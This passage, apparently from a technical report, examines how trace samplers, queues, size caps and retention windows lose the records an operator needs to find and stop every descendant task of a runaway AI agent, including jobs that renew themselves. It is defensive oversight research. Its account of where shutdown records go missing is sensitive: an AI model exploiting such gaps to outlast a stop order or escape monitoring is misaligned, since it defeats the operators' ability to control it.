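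The storage problem can therefore be solved, but the delay remains. The processor normally forwards a trace only after deciding on it. With a 20-day wait, an operator who wants to stop an agent on day 3 would find nothing about it in the trace store, because all its spans would still be in the collector. Even with a two-hour wait, the store would hold nothing about a tree until its workers had finished. The operator also has to choose the wait in advance, without knowing how far ahead a future worker will schedule a job.

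Bigger caches add no delay and use little memory. Refinery needs 4 to 6 bytes for each deleted trace it records and about 200 for each kept trace. At those sizes, 20 days of decisions for the example service, covering 18 million deleted traces and 2 million kept ones, would fit in about half a gigabyte. By default, though, Refinery records only 1 million deleted traces, at most about 27 hours' worth for the example service, and OpenTelemetry's caches are off until an operator sets their sizes. Kept and deleted traces have separate caches, so an operator who sets only the cache for kept traces still gets new decisions on late spans from deleted ones.

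A cache prevents half-kept trees by applying the same decision to the workers and the job as to the agents above them, but for 90% of the example's requests that decision is to delete. The cache also belongs to one collector and normally sits in its memory. A restart at any time in the 20 days empties it, and a change in the list of collectors can send the job's span to another machine without that entry.

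A policy that keeps every agent's trace avoids the wait. The processor can forward spans as soon as the policy matches, so the record reaches the store early and includes quiet runs. The operator is then no longer sampling agents and pays to store everything they produce. The policy also has to match a label on every task's spans. If only the orchestrating agent carries the label, the processor will keep the agent's spans but delete the job's span on day 20, because the decision to keep the trace will no longer be in its memory.

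## Rate limits, full queues and size caps

A team can lose spans even with every sampler set to 100%. Each stage between a task and the trace store has limited capacity, and when too much data arrives at once, most stages discard the excess to keep the application or the store running. These limits may discard nothing when traffic is light, but they take effect when thousands of spans arrive together or a single trace grows very large. An agent that starts thousands of tasks within seconds can cause both.

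### Token buckets

Many rate limits work like a bucket of tokens that refills at a steady pace. The tail sampling processor offers one as a policy called bytes limiting, which keeps traces up to a set volume of data. OpenTelemetry gives an example with a refill rate of 1,048,576 bytes per second and a burst capacity of 5,242,880 bytes, or about 1 MB and 5 MB. Each token stands for one byte:

1. The bucket gains 1,048,576 tokens every second until it holds 5,242,880, and then gains no more.
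2. When a trace comes up for a decision, the policy measures its size and removes that many tokens.
3. If the bucket holds too few tokens, the policy rejects the trace.

A typical span takes about 500 bytes, according to Grafana Labs' *Manage trace ingestion*, so a tree of 26 tasks with one span each takes 13,000 bytes. The refill covers about 80 such trees per second, far more than the 12 that the example service produces. But if a customer starts 1,000 runs at once and they all come up for a decision within the same second, the policy rejects about 517 trees, because a full bucket covers 403 and that second's refill another 80. Other customers' traces draw on the same tokens.

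The burst capacity also limits the size of a single trace. The bucket holds at most 5,242,880 tokens, so the policy rejects any trace of more than about 10,500 spans, even when no other traces are arriving. If the operator leaves the burst capacity unset, it defaults to twice the refill rate, and the limit falls to about 4,200 spans.

Another policy can still keep a trace that the bytes limit rejects, so a rule that keeps all agent traces overrides the limit. The losses occur when bytes limiting is the only policy, or when the operator combines it with the agent rule so that a trace must satisfy both.

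### Samplers that cap traces per second

Some head samplers limit the number of traces per second instead of recording a fixed percentage. Jaeger's rate-limiting sampler does this with a leaky bucket, and a sample configuration in Jaeger's documentation caps one service at 5 traces per second. When a service receives λ requests per second and λ exceeds the cap c, the sampler records a fraction c ÷ λ of them. If traffic then grows tenfold, that fraction falls to a tenth of its previous value.

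Datadog's tracing libraries have a cap that a careful team could easily overlook. By default, a helper program called the Datadog Agent adjusts sampling rates to collect about 10 traces per second overall, according to Datadog's *Ingestion Mechanisms*. A team that wants every trace can write a rule that sets the rate to 100%. But Datadog's *Ingestion Controls* explains that setting a rate by hand also turns on a rate limiter, which by default allows each service instance 100 traces per second. Above that limit, the library drops whole traces at the root, and the team has to raise the limit separately.

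X-Ray, the tracing service from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, combines a cap with a percentage. By default, it samples the first request each second plus 5% of any others, according to AWS's *Configuring sampling rules*. AWS calls the guaranteed part the reservoir.

The table shows roughly what share of requests each of these settings records, assuming that one instance receives all the traffic.

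| Setting | 12 requests per second | 1,000 requests in one second |
|---|---|---|
| Jaeger, 5 traces per second | 42% | 0.5% |
| Datadog, rule set to 100% | 100% | 10% |
| X-Ray default | 13% | 5% |

Because these samplers act at the root, they drop whole trees. X-Ray can temporarily raise its sampling rate when it detects an anomaly, but the higher rate applies only to later requests.

An operator can set an X-Ray rule's sampling rate to 100%, but AWS's best-practice guide *Sampling rules* advises against this because traces are not meant for auditing or forensic analysis, and a 100% rate can create "a false expectation" that X-Ray never loses one. By default, programs send their data to X-Ray over UDP, a network protocol that does not confirm delivery. AWS also recommends always setting a reservoir size, partly to protect against malicious attacks and configuration errors, which are also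 reasons an operator might need to shut something down.

### The queue inside each program

After a program records a span, its tracing library has to send the span off without slowing the program down. OpenTelemetry's libraries normally use a batch processor, which puts each finished span in a queue in memory. OpenTelemetry specifies these defaults:

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Queue size | 2,048 spans |
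| Largest batch | 512 spans |
| Delay between batches | 5 seconds, or less if 512 spans are waiting |
| Time limit for one export | 30 seconds |

The processor sends one batch at a time. New spans wait in the queue during an export, and the processor drops any that arrive when the queue is full.

Suppose one program runs an agent with 5,000 short tasks, and the collector stops responding just before they end. The exporter is still trying to send an earlier batch, so nothing leaves the queue. The first 2,048 spans fill it, and the processor drops the rest:

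5,000 − 2,048 = 2,952 spans lost

If the exporter was idle when the burst began, it takes the first 512 spans as a batch. The source code in Debian's *batch_span_processor.go* shows that OpenTelemetry's Go library stores that batch separately from the queue, so the program can hold 2,560 spans and loses only 2,440 at first. But if the export then times out, the processor has to drop the batch, which brings the loss back to 2,952. If the collector stays down, the four batches left in the queue also time out one after another, and two minutes later all 5,000 spans have been lost.

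An agent that waits for its tasks ends after them, so its span reaches the queue last and is especially at risk of being dropped. If the queue is still full, the store receives up to 2,048 orphaned task spans and no span for the agent that started them.

How many spans a process loses depends on how many tasks end together. While the exporter is stalled, a process loses none of a burst of 2,000 spans, 59% of 5,000 and 90% of 20,000. The loss also depends on where the tasks run, because each process has its own queue. If the 5,000 tasks ran in 100 separate processes, each queue would receive only 50 spans. The worst case is a fan-out (one task starting many others) inside a single process, such as when an agent process runs all its subagents itself.

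A fast exporter would prevent most of this loss. If each export took a tenth of a second, the processor could send about 5,000 spans per second and might handle the whole burst. But a large fan-out can slow exports, because the tasks' model calls and tool uses also produce spans and many programs send to the same collector.

Elastic's tracing software has a similar queue. In the company forum thread *Distributed tracing missing expansion for one service*, a user reported that traces were incomplete in production, at about 50,000 requests per minute, but complete in a test system, at about one per minute. The production log contained the message "Queue is full (256 items), skipping". The user suspected that an undersized server was part of the problem.

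Operators can enlarge the queue. A queue of 5,000 would have held the burst in the example until the collector recovered. In Go, they can also make the program wait for space instead of dropping spans, though OpenTelemetry warns that this can severely affect the application's performance. Neither setting helps with a batch whose export fails.

### Tasks that have not ended

Only finished spans enter the queue. In OpenTelemetry's C++ library, for example, the batch processor does nothing when a span starts, according to OpenTelemetry's *Class BatchSpanProcessor*. The store therefore never contains a running worker's own span.

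If the worker's process crashes or an operator kills it, the parent span of its model calls never ends, so the tracing library never exports it. A worker that is still running looks the same in the trace store as one that crashed an hour ago, because both have finished model calls whose parent span is missing. A worker that has not completed its first operation has no spans of its own in the store. An operator can flush the tracing library's queue before killing a program, but this sends only spans that have ended, and a slow flush may time out before it finishes.

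OpenTelemetry's specification requires every library to accept custom span processors and call them at the start and end of each recorded span, so a team could write one that sends a short record when a span starts. The specification suggests a simpler processor that keeps references to active spans and regularly prints a list of them. That list would show which spans are live in one program, for as long as the program is running.

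Even a custom processor could not guarantee a record for every running task. The library calls the processor on the thread that starts the span, and under the specification this call should not block. A task can therefore begin before the store confirms its record, unless a trusted launcher that starts all tasks writes the record first.

AWS says a program can send X-Ray a fragment of a segment, the service's main type of record, to show that a request is in progress. If the program does this, an operator could use the fragments to find a task that is still running. The fragments travel over UDP by default, so X-Ray may never receive some of them.

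### Caps on the size and age of a trace

Trace stores also have limits, partly because very large traces use a lot of memory. Grafana Labs reports that traces with 100,000 to 1 million spans, or traces that last minutes or hours, cause memory spikes throughout Tempo, its trace store.

Caps on trace size differ widely. X-Ray allows 500 KB per trace if a program sends its segments in batches and 100 KB if it does not, according to AWS re:Post's *How do I resolve the trace quota error in X-Ray?*. AWS does not let customers raise either limit. Among monitoring companies, Sematext allows 2,000 spans per trace (*Trace Data Limits*), and Sumo Logic allows 10,000, or 1,000 through an older type of connection (*Troubleshoot Ingest*). Chronosphere allows 100,000 and rejects the whole trace if it has more (*Tracing ingest limits*). Tempo allows 5 MB by default and drops part of any larger trace.

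The table applies these caps to a very large agent run of 2,400 tasks with 50 spans each, or 120,000 spans. It assumes 500 bytes per span, though agents' spans are often larger.

| Trace store | Cap per trace | Spans kept out of 120,000 |
|---|---|---|
| X-Ray | 100–500 KB | about 200–1,000 |
| Sematext | 2,000 spans | 2,000 |
| Sumo Logic | 10,000 spans | 10,000 |
| Tempo | 5 MB | about 10,000 |
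| Chronosphere | 100,000 spans | 0 |

With one span per task, the original tree of 26 tasks would fit under every cap. With 50 spans per task, it would have 1,300 spans and take up 650 KB, which is too much for X-Ray. Even a simple program can exceed that limit. A copy of an AWS guide in AWS Notes warns that a single function can leave an incomplete trace if it sends many messages to a queue in one run.

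Age limits affect long tasks, however small their traces. Chronosphere drops any span that started more than 10 minutes ago. Programs normally export a span only when it ends, so Chronosphere would lose the main span of every task that ran for longer than 10 minutes. If a worker ran for two hours, Chronosphere would accept the spans of its short model calls but drop the worker's own span, leaving the others as orphans.

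Other services allow more time. Datadog accepts timestamps up to 18 hours old, and Sematext up to 30 days. Sumo Logic drops spans older than 24 hours and requires all spans of a trace to fall within a 24-hour window, so it cannot store the day-20 job in the same trace as the worker that scheduled it. It suggests using logs to follow operations that last more than a day.

Stores also limit the total flow of data. By default, each Tempo distributor, the component that receives data, accepts up to 15 MB per second from one customer, or about 30,000 spans, with bursts of up to 20 MB. X-Ray accepts up to 2,600 segments per second. The example service averages about 300 new tasks per second, so at 10 segments per task it would exceed X-Ray's quota on an ordinary day.

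Tempo also limits each of its live-stores, the components that hold recent data, to 10,000 active traces per customer. If the example's workers run for two hours, about 83,000 requests are in progress at any moment. A live-store handling all of them could far exceed the limit if frequent model calls keep the traces active.

These limits are most likely to discard data during an incident. *SamplingRateLimit*, from the monitoring company Dash0, explains that a rate limit helps when a system-wide outage suddenly produces a huge number of error spans. Chronosphere adds capacity automatically as traffic grows, but a sudden spike can trigger surge protection, which drops trace data until the new capacity is ready. A runaway agent produces the same kind of spike, and the dropped spans may include the only records of tasks the agent has just started.

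### What drop counters reveal

Most of these systems count what they discard. OpenTelemetry is drafting standard metrics for tracing libraries, including a count of the spans that a processor has handled. Spans lost to a full queue are counted under the label `queue_full`, so after the burst of 5,000 tasks, the counter would show 2,952 under that label but not which tasks they belonged to. The other labels identify only the processor, with names such as `batching_span_processor/0`, which the program reuses after a restart.

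The counter can also understate the loss, because a span counts as successfully processed once the processor hands it to the exporter, even if the export then fails. If the collector stays down and the remaining 2,048 spans time out, the `queue_full` count remains at 2,952.

OpenTelemetry's draft also includes the number of spans a program has started and the number still running, which an operator can compare with the number in the trace store. If a program has started 5,000 spans, none are still running and the store holds 2,048, then 2,952 are missing. When several agents share a program, however, the operator can't tell from these totals which agent's tree is incomplete.

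Some trace stores offer a little more detail. AWS's *Trace* describes a flag, LimitExceeded, that X-Ray sets on a trace that exceeds its size cap. An operator can see from the flag which tree is incomplete, but not how many tasks are missing or where they belong in it. Sumo Logic writes an audit event when it drops spans. Its sample event includes the number of spans (57) and the reason, but no trace ID.

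Tempo's counter sorts discarded spans by reason. An operator can also have the distributors log the trace ID and attributes of every span they discard because of the rate limit. An operator who turned this on before an incident can see which trees have gaps and perhaps identify some of the missing tasks. Spans discarded because a trace is too large, or because too many traces are active, appear only in the live-stores' debug-level logs.

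A search can also miss spans that Tempo has not discarded. During heavy traffic, a live-store may fall behind in reading new data. By default, it answers the search with whatever data it has, but an operator can configure it so that the search returns an error instead.

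## Retention windows and tasks that outlive their records

Trace stores eventually delete even the spans that get past every sampler, queue and size cap. The retention window usually runs from the date of the span or its trace, whether or not the tasks it describes have finished. A short window suits debugging because engineers rarely investigate a slow request from last month. In a shutdown, however, an old record matters if its task still has live descendants, and trace stores do not normally check for them before deleting the record.

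### How trace stores delete spans

Most stores delete records by age, but they differ in how much they delete at a time. Langfuse, a tracing tool for AI applications, deletes individual steps. According to Langfuse's *Data Retention*, a nightly clean-up removes every recorded step that started longer ago than the project's limit. A tree whose tasks run weeks apart therefore disappears from the top down, because the root and the agents nearest to it are the oldest. If a task runs for longer than the limit and its span arrives only when it ends, the next clean-up deletes the span.

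Other stores delete in bulk. Tempo packs spans into large files called blocks and merges small blocks into bigger ones, according to Grafana's *Compaction*. Grafana says that Tempo checks every hour by default for blocks past the retention window. A search reads only the blocks on a list that Tempo refreshes every five minutes, so if the refresh fails, a search can miss blocks that are still in storage.

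Jaeger can keep its spans in Elasticsearch, a search database, with one index per day by default. According to Jaeger's guide *Elasticsearch*, the operator has to delete old indices, either by scheduling a clean-up job or by giving Elasticsearch a deletion policy. The guide's example starts a new index every two days and deletes indices older than 14 days. If the clean-up job counts from the day an index began, a span written on the index's last day is kept for only 12 days.

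Some stores delete by number instead. Jaeger can also hold traces in memory, with an optional cap on how many, but it loses all of them when the process exits. Jaeger's *Memory* recommends this only for getting started. Mirantis' *KOF Tracing*, the guide to a cloud software company's monitoring package, describes a default setup of this kind that holds 100,000 traces and evicts the oldest when it is full. The window then depends on traffic:

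100,000 traces ÷ 1,000,000 traces per day = 0.1 days, or 2.4 hours

On an ordinary day, the example service would lose its oldest trace after 2.4 hours. A customer who started 100,000 agent runs at once would push out every other trace in the store.

Many commercial services sort traces into tiers. Datadog makes every span it receives searchable for a rolling 15 minutes, then keeps only those selected by a retention filter searchable, according to its *Trace Retention*. The built-in filter keeps a uniform 1% of traces for 30 days, plus a selection that favours errors and slow requests. A quick agent run without errors therefore has little more than a 1% chance of staying searchable, even if the team sets every earlier sampler to 100%.

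A team can write its own filter to keep all agent spans for 15 days, but only the first custom filter that matches a span applies to it. A filter that keeps 10% of all production spans will therefore override a later filter that keeps 100% of agent spans.

Other products keep a trace longer when a user opens it or a rule selects it. Splunk, a monitoring company, keeps traces for 8 days unless a user opens them, according to its *Configure extended trace retention*. In LangSmith, LangChain's agent tracing service, an automation rule can move traces to a longer retention tier. LangChain's *Data retention* notes that a rule matching a single step extends the whole trace. This preserves the links between tasks, but only in traces that a rule matched.

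A store may also remove its search index before it removes the spans. In an older version of Zipkin, an open-source tracing system, the index expired after 3 days and the spans after 7, according to Zipkin's *Class CassandraStorage.Builder*. From day 3 to day 7, an engineer could still fetch a trace by its ID but could not find it by service or name. Similarly, Jaeger's Elasticsearch example removes indices from the search list after 7 days, a week before deleting them. During that week, Jaeger's searches return nothing from those indices, although an operator could still query Elasticsearch directly.

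### Current retention periods

Retention periods differ by product and sometimes by plan. Datadog's *Data Retention Periods* lists its agent traces separately from ordinary traces, and Microsoft's *Manage data retention in a Log Analytics workspace* covers Azure Monitor, whose Application Insights feature stores traces. AWS and Google Cloud don't let customers change how long traces are kept. LangChain's *Overview* gives the period for LangSmith's shorter tier, and Jaeger's sample configuration gives the default for Jaeger with the Cassandra database.

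| System | Default | Longest setting | Date of figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datadog, ordinary traces | 15 or 30 days, by plan | 30 days | July 2026 |
| Datadog, agent traces | 15 days | 90 days, by plan | July 2026 |
| AWS X-Ray | 30 days | 30 days | July 2026 |
| Google Cloud Trace | 30 days | 30 days | September 2026 |
| Microsoft Azure Monitor, Application Insights | 90 days | 2 years for ordinary queries, 12 years in total | March 2026 |
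| Grafana Tempo | 14 days | operator's choice | undated |
| Jaeger on Elasticsearch | no deletion until the operator arranges it | operator's choice | undated |
| Jaeger on Cassandra | 48 hours | operator's choice | version 2.6 |
| LangChain's LangSmith | 14 days | 180 days | May 2026 (default), November 2026 (longest) |
| Langfuse | no deletion | no deletion | November 2026 |

LangSmith's longer tier kept traces for 400 days until 14 September 2026, when LangChain reduced the maximum for customers of its hosted service to 180 days. Langfuse deletes nothing unless a project sets a retention limit, but its hosted plans restrict how far back customers can view their data, from 30 days on the free plan to 3 years on the most expensive ones.

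Some services are outside the range in the table. Yandex Cloud's *Limitations* (July 2026) lists a 4-day retention period for all spans, while LangWatch, another tool for tracing agents, keeps data for 49 days by default.

Default retention periods can also differ between packages of the same software. Tempo's own default is 14 days, but Charmhub's *Manage tracing storage* lists 30 days for a version distributed by Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux. In the Grafana forum thread *Cannot query traces from Tempo after 48h*, a user who needed 30 days of traces in production could not find any older than two days. The configuration contained a 48-hour retention setting, and the user asked whether changing it would solve the problem.

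### A stop order on day 21

Suppose the example service records every span and its trace store deletes each one after 15 days. This time the job starts on day 20 and is still running on day 21, when an order arrives to stop everything the original request started.

| Day | Event | What the store holds from the request |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the request creates 26 tasks, one of them the waiting job | the complete tree, once the agents and workers have ended |
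| 15 | the spans from day 0 expire | nothing |
| 20 | the job starts | spans of the job's completed steps, if any |
| 21 | the stop order arrives | the same |

An operator who looks up the request by customer and date finds nothing, and so has no trace ID to search for. If an application log still contains the ID, a search for it may return model calls or other steps that the job has already completed, because the job inherited the ID. Those steps have no visible parent, since the job's own span will not reach the store until the job ends. The operator can tell that something from the request is running, but not which worker scheduled it or whether other workers scheduled jobs too.

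If the order had come on day 10, the operator would have found all the links and could have cancelled the job before it ran. Between day 15 and day 20, the store has no records with the request's trace ID. The scheduler still has the job and the header the worker stored with it, but the parent ID in that header refers to a deleted span.

On each of the last 20 days, workers in the example service scheduled a million of the jobs now waiting. With a retention window of W days, where W is less than 20, the number of waiting jobs that have outlived all their spans is:

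1 million × (20 − W)

At 15 days, this is 5 million jobs. At Jaeger's 48-hour default for Cassandra, it is 18 million.

A 30-day window would keep the spans from day 0 until after the job runs, but a store may still not allow the job to be added to its trace. AWS allows updates to recorded X-Ray trace data for seven days. *Tips for Using AWS X-Ray Traces for Long-Running Requests* describes a test by the software company Flexera, which found that X-Ray can close a slow trace even earlier and reject later updates. The day-20 job comes 13 days after the official period ends, so X-Ray could be set to keep the original tree for 30 days and still have no record of the job in that trace.

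### How long a fixed window has to be

Let D be the longest delay between the recording of a task and the end of its last descendant. Let N be the time it takes somebody to notice a problem, and A the audit period, during which the operator may have to prove that the shutdown missed nothing. A fixed window W is long enough only if:

W > D + N + A

A retention window of D + N + A days covers the worst case. A task's record dates from day 0, and its last descendant does something harmful just before ending on day D. Somebody notices N days later, and an auditor may ask for the day-0 record at any time during the following A days. If somebody notices while descendants are still running and shuts them down, a shorter window would be enough, but an operator cannot plan on that.

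In the example, if the job finishes within minutes on day 20 and somebody notices a problem the next day, D is 20 and N is 1. With an audit period of 180 days, the window must exceed 201 days. The fixed 30 days of AWS and Google Cloud would leave 9 days for the audit, and Datadog's longest window for agent traces would leave 69. LangSmith's maximum of 400 days would have been enough, but in September 2026 it dropped to 180 days, which is too short. Azure Monitor's ordinary queries reach back up to two years, so it can meet the condition.

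Application Insights, part of Azure Monitor, divides a trace among several tables. Incoming requests go into one table and outgoing calls into another, and an operator can set a separate retention window for each. A request handled by one program usually has an outgoing call from another program as its parent. If the operator shortens the window for outgoing calls to save money, the requests remain after their parents are deleted, so the trace tree stays connected only as long as the shortest window among the tables.

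D is also hard to estimate from past data. A team might set the window by searching its traces for the longest gap between a task and its last descendant, but a store with a 15-day window can't show a gap longer than 15 days, because it has already deleted the earlier record. Even a complete history would not rule out a longer gap in the future, since a worker could schedule a job further ahead than any before it.

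### Jobs that renew themselves

Many scheduled jobs schedule their own next run. Suppose the example's job schedules a copy of itself for 20 days later, and each copy does the same, so copy n runs on day 20n. The link between the original worker and the first job dates from day 0, so a store that keeps records for W days will have deleted it before copy n runs if n is larger than W ÷ 20.

| Window | First copy to run after the link has expired | Day |
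|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 1 | 20 |
| 30 days | 2 | 40 |
| 180 days | 10 | 200 |
| 730 days | 37 | 740 |
| 4,383 days (12 years) | 220 | 4,400 |

A longer window only delays the break. The original worker never has a last descendant, so D has no upper limit and no fixed window satisfies the condition. The same is true of an agent that runs indefinitely as a service.

With a 30-day window, an operator searching on day 41 would find the second copy and its parent, the first copy. The first copy's parent is the worker, whose spans expired on day 30, so the search stops there. As with any orphan span, the operator can use the shared trace ID to stop the whole tree but not a single subagent's branch. With a 15-day window, the store is empty for five days of every 20-day cycle, from the time one copy's spans expire until the next copy runs.

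A fixed window could work if the operator capped the age of every tree, which would limit D. Otherwise, the operator has to wait until the whole tree has ended to delete its records, instead of deleting them on a set date. Langfuse's Halo feature already does a narrower version of this for conversations, keeping an expired conversation until its unfinished runs have ended.

### Extending the window after an incident

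Under the bill before the U.S. Congress, the duty to preserve telemetry would begin only when a shutdown order is issued. Whether an operator can then stop records from expiring depends on the store that holds them.

Azure Monitor gives operators the most flexibility to change retention periods. When an operator lengthens the period, Microsoft applies the new one to all data it has not yet removed. If an operator shortens the total period by mistake, they have 30 days to reverse the change before Microsoft removes the data.

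In LangSmith, changing a project's default tier affects only new traces, so the operator has to upgrade existing traces individually by programmatically adding feedback with an option that extends retention. Customers can also limit the number of extended traces per month to control their bills. Once they reach the limit, LangChain blocks any further action that would extend a trace. A limit chosen for an ordinary month could therefore prevent a company from preserving the traces of an incident until someone raises the limit.

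LangWatch stores the retention period with each row of data, and a new setting leaves old rows unchanged unless the operator applies it to them.

Datadog keeps any trace that a user has viewed for as long as the customer's account exists. Splunk also keeps viewed traces longer, but only if somebody opens them within 7 days and 20 hours. An operator can preserve a single suspicious agent's traces by opening them manually. This is impractical for the example service's million traces a day, and it favours traces that already looked suspicious. A job on day 20 may descend from a task whose trace nobody had reason to open.

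An operator using X-Ray or Google Cloud Trace would have to copy the data elsewhere before it is 30 days old. Google Cloud's *Trace storage overview* says that customers cannot modify the storage buckets but can link the data to BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, and query it there. The operator could then save the query results separately. Langfuse offers scheduled exports to cloud storage for the same purpose.

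No setting restores expired traces. LangChain's *Can I recover deleted traces in LangSmith?* (2026) says its support team cannot restore a deleted trace, whether a user deleted it or its retention period ran out. In the example, an order on day 21 comes six days after the links disappeared.

### Rules that require keeping and rules that require deleting

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months (Article 19). Organisations that use these systems have the same duty (Article 26). Both requirements apply unless other EU or national law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. They were originally due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying that date to December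 2027 at the latest, so operators have to check which date now applies to their systems.

Six calendar months last 181 to 184 days, a few days longer than LangSmith's new maximum, so a company that relied on LangSmith for these logs would have to export them. Datadog, X-Ray, Google Cloud Trace and Azure Monitor have default windows of only 15 to 90 days. The logs that the Act requires are meant to help identify risks and monitor how a system operates, and the Act does not explicitly require them to list every descendant. A self-renewing job can also outlast the fixed six-month window.

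Some industries set minimum retention periods. PCI DSS, the security standard for companies that handle payment cards, requires them to keep audit logs for at least 12 months, with the most recent three months available for immediate analysis. Spans fall under this rule only if a company uses them as its audit log, but the same split between recent and older records would suit lineage, because an operator stopping an agent needs an answer within seconds, while an auditor can wait for a slower search.

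Keeping traces for longer can conflict with privacy law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows an organisation to keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose of processing requires, and sets no general number of days. LangChain gives two reasons for setting retention periods, cost and compliance with such laws. An agent's spans often contain prompts and outputs, which may include names, addresses or medical details. A company that keeps the spans for years in case it has to prove that a shutdown was complete would need to justify that purpose.

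Microsoft warns that a workspace set to keep data for 30 days may keep it for 31, which can be a problem for customers whose privacy policies promise deletion after exactly 30 days. It offers a separate setting for these customers.

Companies including OpenAI and Anthropic offer certain business customers zero data retention agreements, under which they do not store prompts and outputs after the model has answered. Depending on its wording, such an agreement may also cover task IDs and start times. If it does, the company keeps no lineage record for that customer's agents beyond what it needs to run them, and an operator would have to rely on the customer's own trace store.

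Both kinds of rule are hardest to satisfy when one record contains everything. A span for a model call may contain both the customer's prompt and the parent ID that links the call to a task, so deleting the span for privacy also deletes the link. A separate record of IDs and times would contain far less personal data, though the GDPR could still apply if the company can connect an ID to a person.

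Vendors already make a similar separation for billing. LangWatch keeps billing records for 13 months even if the customer shortens trace retention to a few weeks. The billing record still shows that somebody paid for a model call, but the trace that identified the task may have been deleted a year earlier.

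## Why a trace store cannot show that nothing is missing

An operator who has to stop an agent starts from whatever tree the trace store still holds. Samplers, queues, size caps and retention windows may all have removed records from it, and the systems' drop counters rarely identify the tasks involved. The operator therefore has to judge from the tree whether it is complete.

### Orphans and silent gaps

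A span contains its parent's ID but, unless somebody adds a count, nothing about its children. If the store loses the record of a task that started others, the spans of those tasks become orphans, and the operator can see that something is missing and roughly where. Without a count, no remaining record refers to a lost task that started no others, so the tree still looks complete.

In the example tree, 20 of the 26 tasks (19 workers and the job) started no others. The remaining six are the orchestrating agent, its four subagents and the worker that scheduled the job. If one record disappears at random, there is a 20 in 26 chance that it leaves no orphan. Most tasks in any wide tree start no others. If every task that starts others starts five, about four-fifths of all tasks start none.

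A whole branch can also disappear without a sign. If the store loses one subagent and its five workers, the operator sees an orchestrating agent with three subagents, which looks like an ordinary tree. Such losses can turn the 26-task tree into 1,760,912 different smaller trees that have a root and no orphans, so an unbroken tree is weak evidence that the record is complete.

Huye, Liu and Sambasivan (2024), in *Systemizing and Mitigating Topological Inconsistencies in Alibaba's Microservice Call-graph Datasets*, measured such gaps in production data. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, has published two sets of traces from its services, and the researchers analysed 12 hours of each. Alibaba's tracing system gives every call a number that encodes its position in the tree, so call 0.2.1.1 comes from call 0.2.1, which comes from call 0.2. If the data contain 0.2 and 0.2.1.1 but not 0.2.1,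 exactly one call is missing between them. But an orphan in OpenTelemetry's format holds only its parent's ID, so a gap of one task looks the same as a gap of three.

The researchers found calls missing between the first and last recorded calls in 35.23% of the 2021 traces and 11.42% of the 2022 traces. For calls missing before the first or after the last, they write that "there is no way to detect this", so the percentages leave out every trace whose only losses were at the ends.

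They also built Casper, a tool that fills interior gaps using the position numbers and the names of the calling and called services. It raised the share of traces with complete connections between services from 58.32% to 83.82% in the 2021 data, and from 86.42% to 98.6% in the 2022 data. But Casper can add only calls it can infer from the surviving records, so a repaired trace can still lack any number of calls at the ends of its branches.

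### The odds of a complete tree

Suppose that each task has one record and that each record reaches the store with probability p, independently of the others. A tree of n tasks is then complete with probability:

p^n

For 26 tasks and 99% delivery, this probability is 0.99^26, or 77%. At 99.9% delivery it is 97.4%, so about 25,700 of the example's million daily trees would still lack at least one record. The table also includes a tree of 100 tasks and the 2,400-task agent run used earlier to test size caps.

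| Delivery rate per record | 26 tasks | 100 tasks | 2,400 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 77.0% | 36.6% | almost 0% |
| 99.9% | 97.4% | 90.5% | 9.1% |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 99.0% | 78.7% |

Large trees are the most likely to be incomplete and the hardest for an operator to check by hand. The example service would have to lose fewer than one record in 26 million to average less than one incomplete tree a day.

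At 99.9% delivery, about 6,000 of the 25,700 incomplete trees would contain an orphan, and the other 19,700 or so would look whole. An operator could estimate the number of trees with silent gaps by counting those with orphans and multiplying by about three. This is a sensible way to monitor a tracing system, but it assumes that records at the ends of branches go missing as often as other records and that losses are independent.

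### Losses that come together

Losses in production violate both assumptions. Huye (2026), in *Characterizing Microservices and Accommodating Tracing Observability Loss*, a dissertation that extends the Alibaba work, describes trace data as "routinely incomplete" and notes that tracing systems drop records during overloads. An overload affects many tasks at once, and a full queue discards consecutive spans from the same process.

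Other losses may be systematic, with the same calls missing every time. *Complexity at Scale* (2025), another analysis of Alibaba's traces, concludes that the missing data probably reflect a systematic lack of visibility or choices Alibaba made when preparing the data for publication.

The pattern of loss matters as much as the amount lost. In each row of this table, the example service loses 1 million of its 26 million daily records, so the store receives 96.2% of them.

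| Which records the store loses | Complete trees | Incomplete, with an orphan | Incomplete, without an orphan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any record, independently | 36% | 21% | 43% |
| All records of some trees | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| The record of every day-20 job | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The middle row resembles an overload that drops whole requests, which on average is much better for the operator than independent loss. But the missing trees are likely to have something in common. If one customer starts 38,000 runs in a minute and overwhelms the collector, the store may lose nearly all of them while other customers' trees arrive intact. The 96% chance of a complete tree does not apply to those 38,000 runs, which are also the ones somebody is most likely to want to stop.

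The bottom row could result from a store that rejects spans arriving more than a day after the rest of their trace. Every tree then has 25 tasks and no orphans, so comparing the trees reveals nothing unusual. An operator who used orphans to estimate losses would find none and conclude that the store was receiving everything.

### Knowing how many tasks ran, but not which

Deliberate sampling is easier to correct for than accidental loss because the team knows the sampling rate. The team can estimate quite accurately how many tasks ran from a small share of the traces.

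*Estimation from Partially Sampled Distributed Traces* (Ertl, 2021), a paper from the monitoring company Dynatrace, gives the mathematics for traces in which each span has its own sampling rate. All spans of a trace share one random number, as under the threshold rule for head sampling, so the probability that a trace is complete equals the lowest sampling rate among its spans.

The simplest estimator uses only complete traces and divides whatever it counts by that lowest rate. With 1% sampling throughout, each stored tree of 26 tasks counts as 2,600. Ertl shows that the estimate is correct on average, and that for a trace with true value q and lowest rate r its variance is:

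q² × (1 ÷ r − 1)

For the example service, the variance is 26² × 99 per request. Over a million independent requests, the standard deviation is about 259,000 tasks, or 1% of the true total of 26 million. An operator with 10,000 stored traces could therefore estimate the day's number of tasks to within about 2% on 19 days out of 20.

When rates differ between services, the simple estimator can be used only if it is known which traces are complete. Ertl points out that this is often unclear, particularly when only spans at the ends of branches are missing. The paper's main contribution is an estimator that does not require this information and also uses partial traces, which reduces the error in many cases. A plain count of tasks can include partial traces by weighting each stored span by the inverse of its own rate. With the earlier mix of rates (100% for orchestrating agents, 10% for subagents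 and 0.1% for workers and jobs), this lowers the typical error in the daily total from about 3.2% to about 2.6%.

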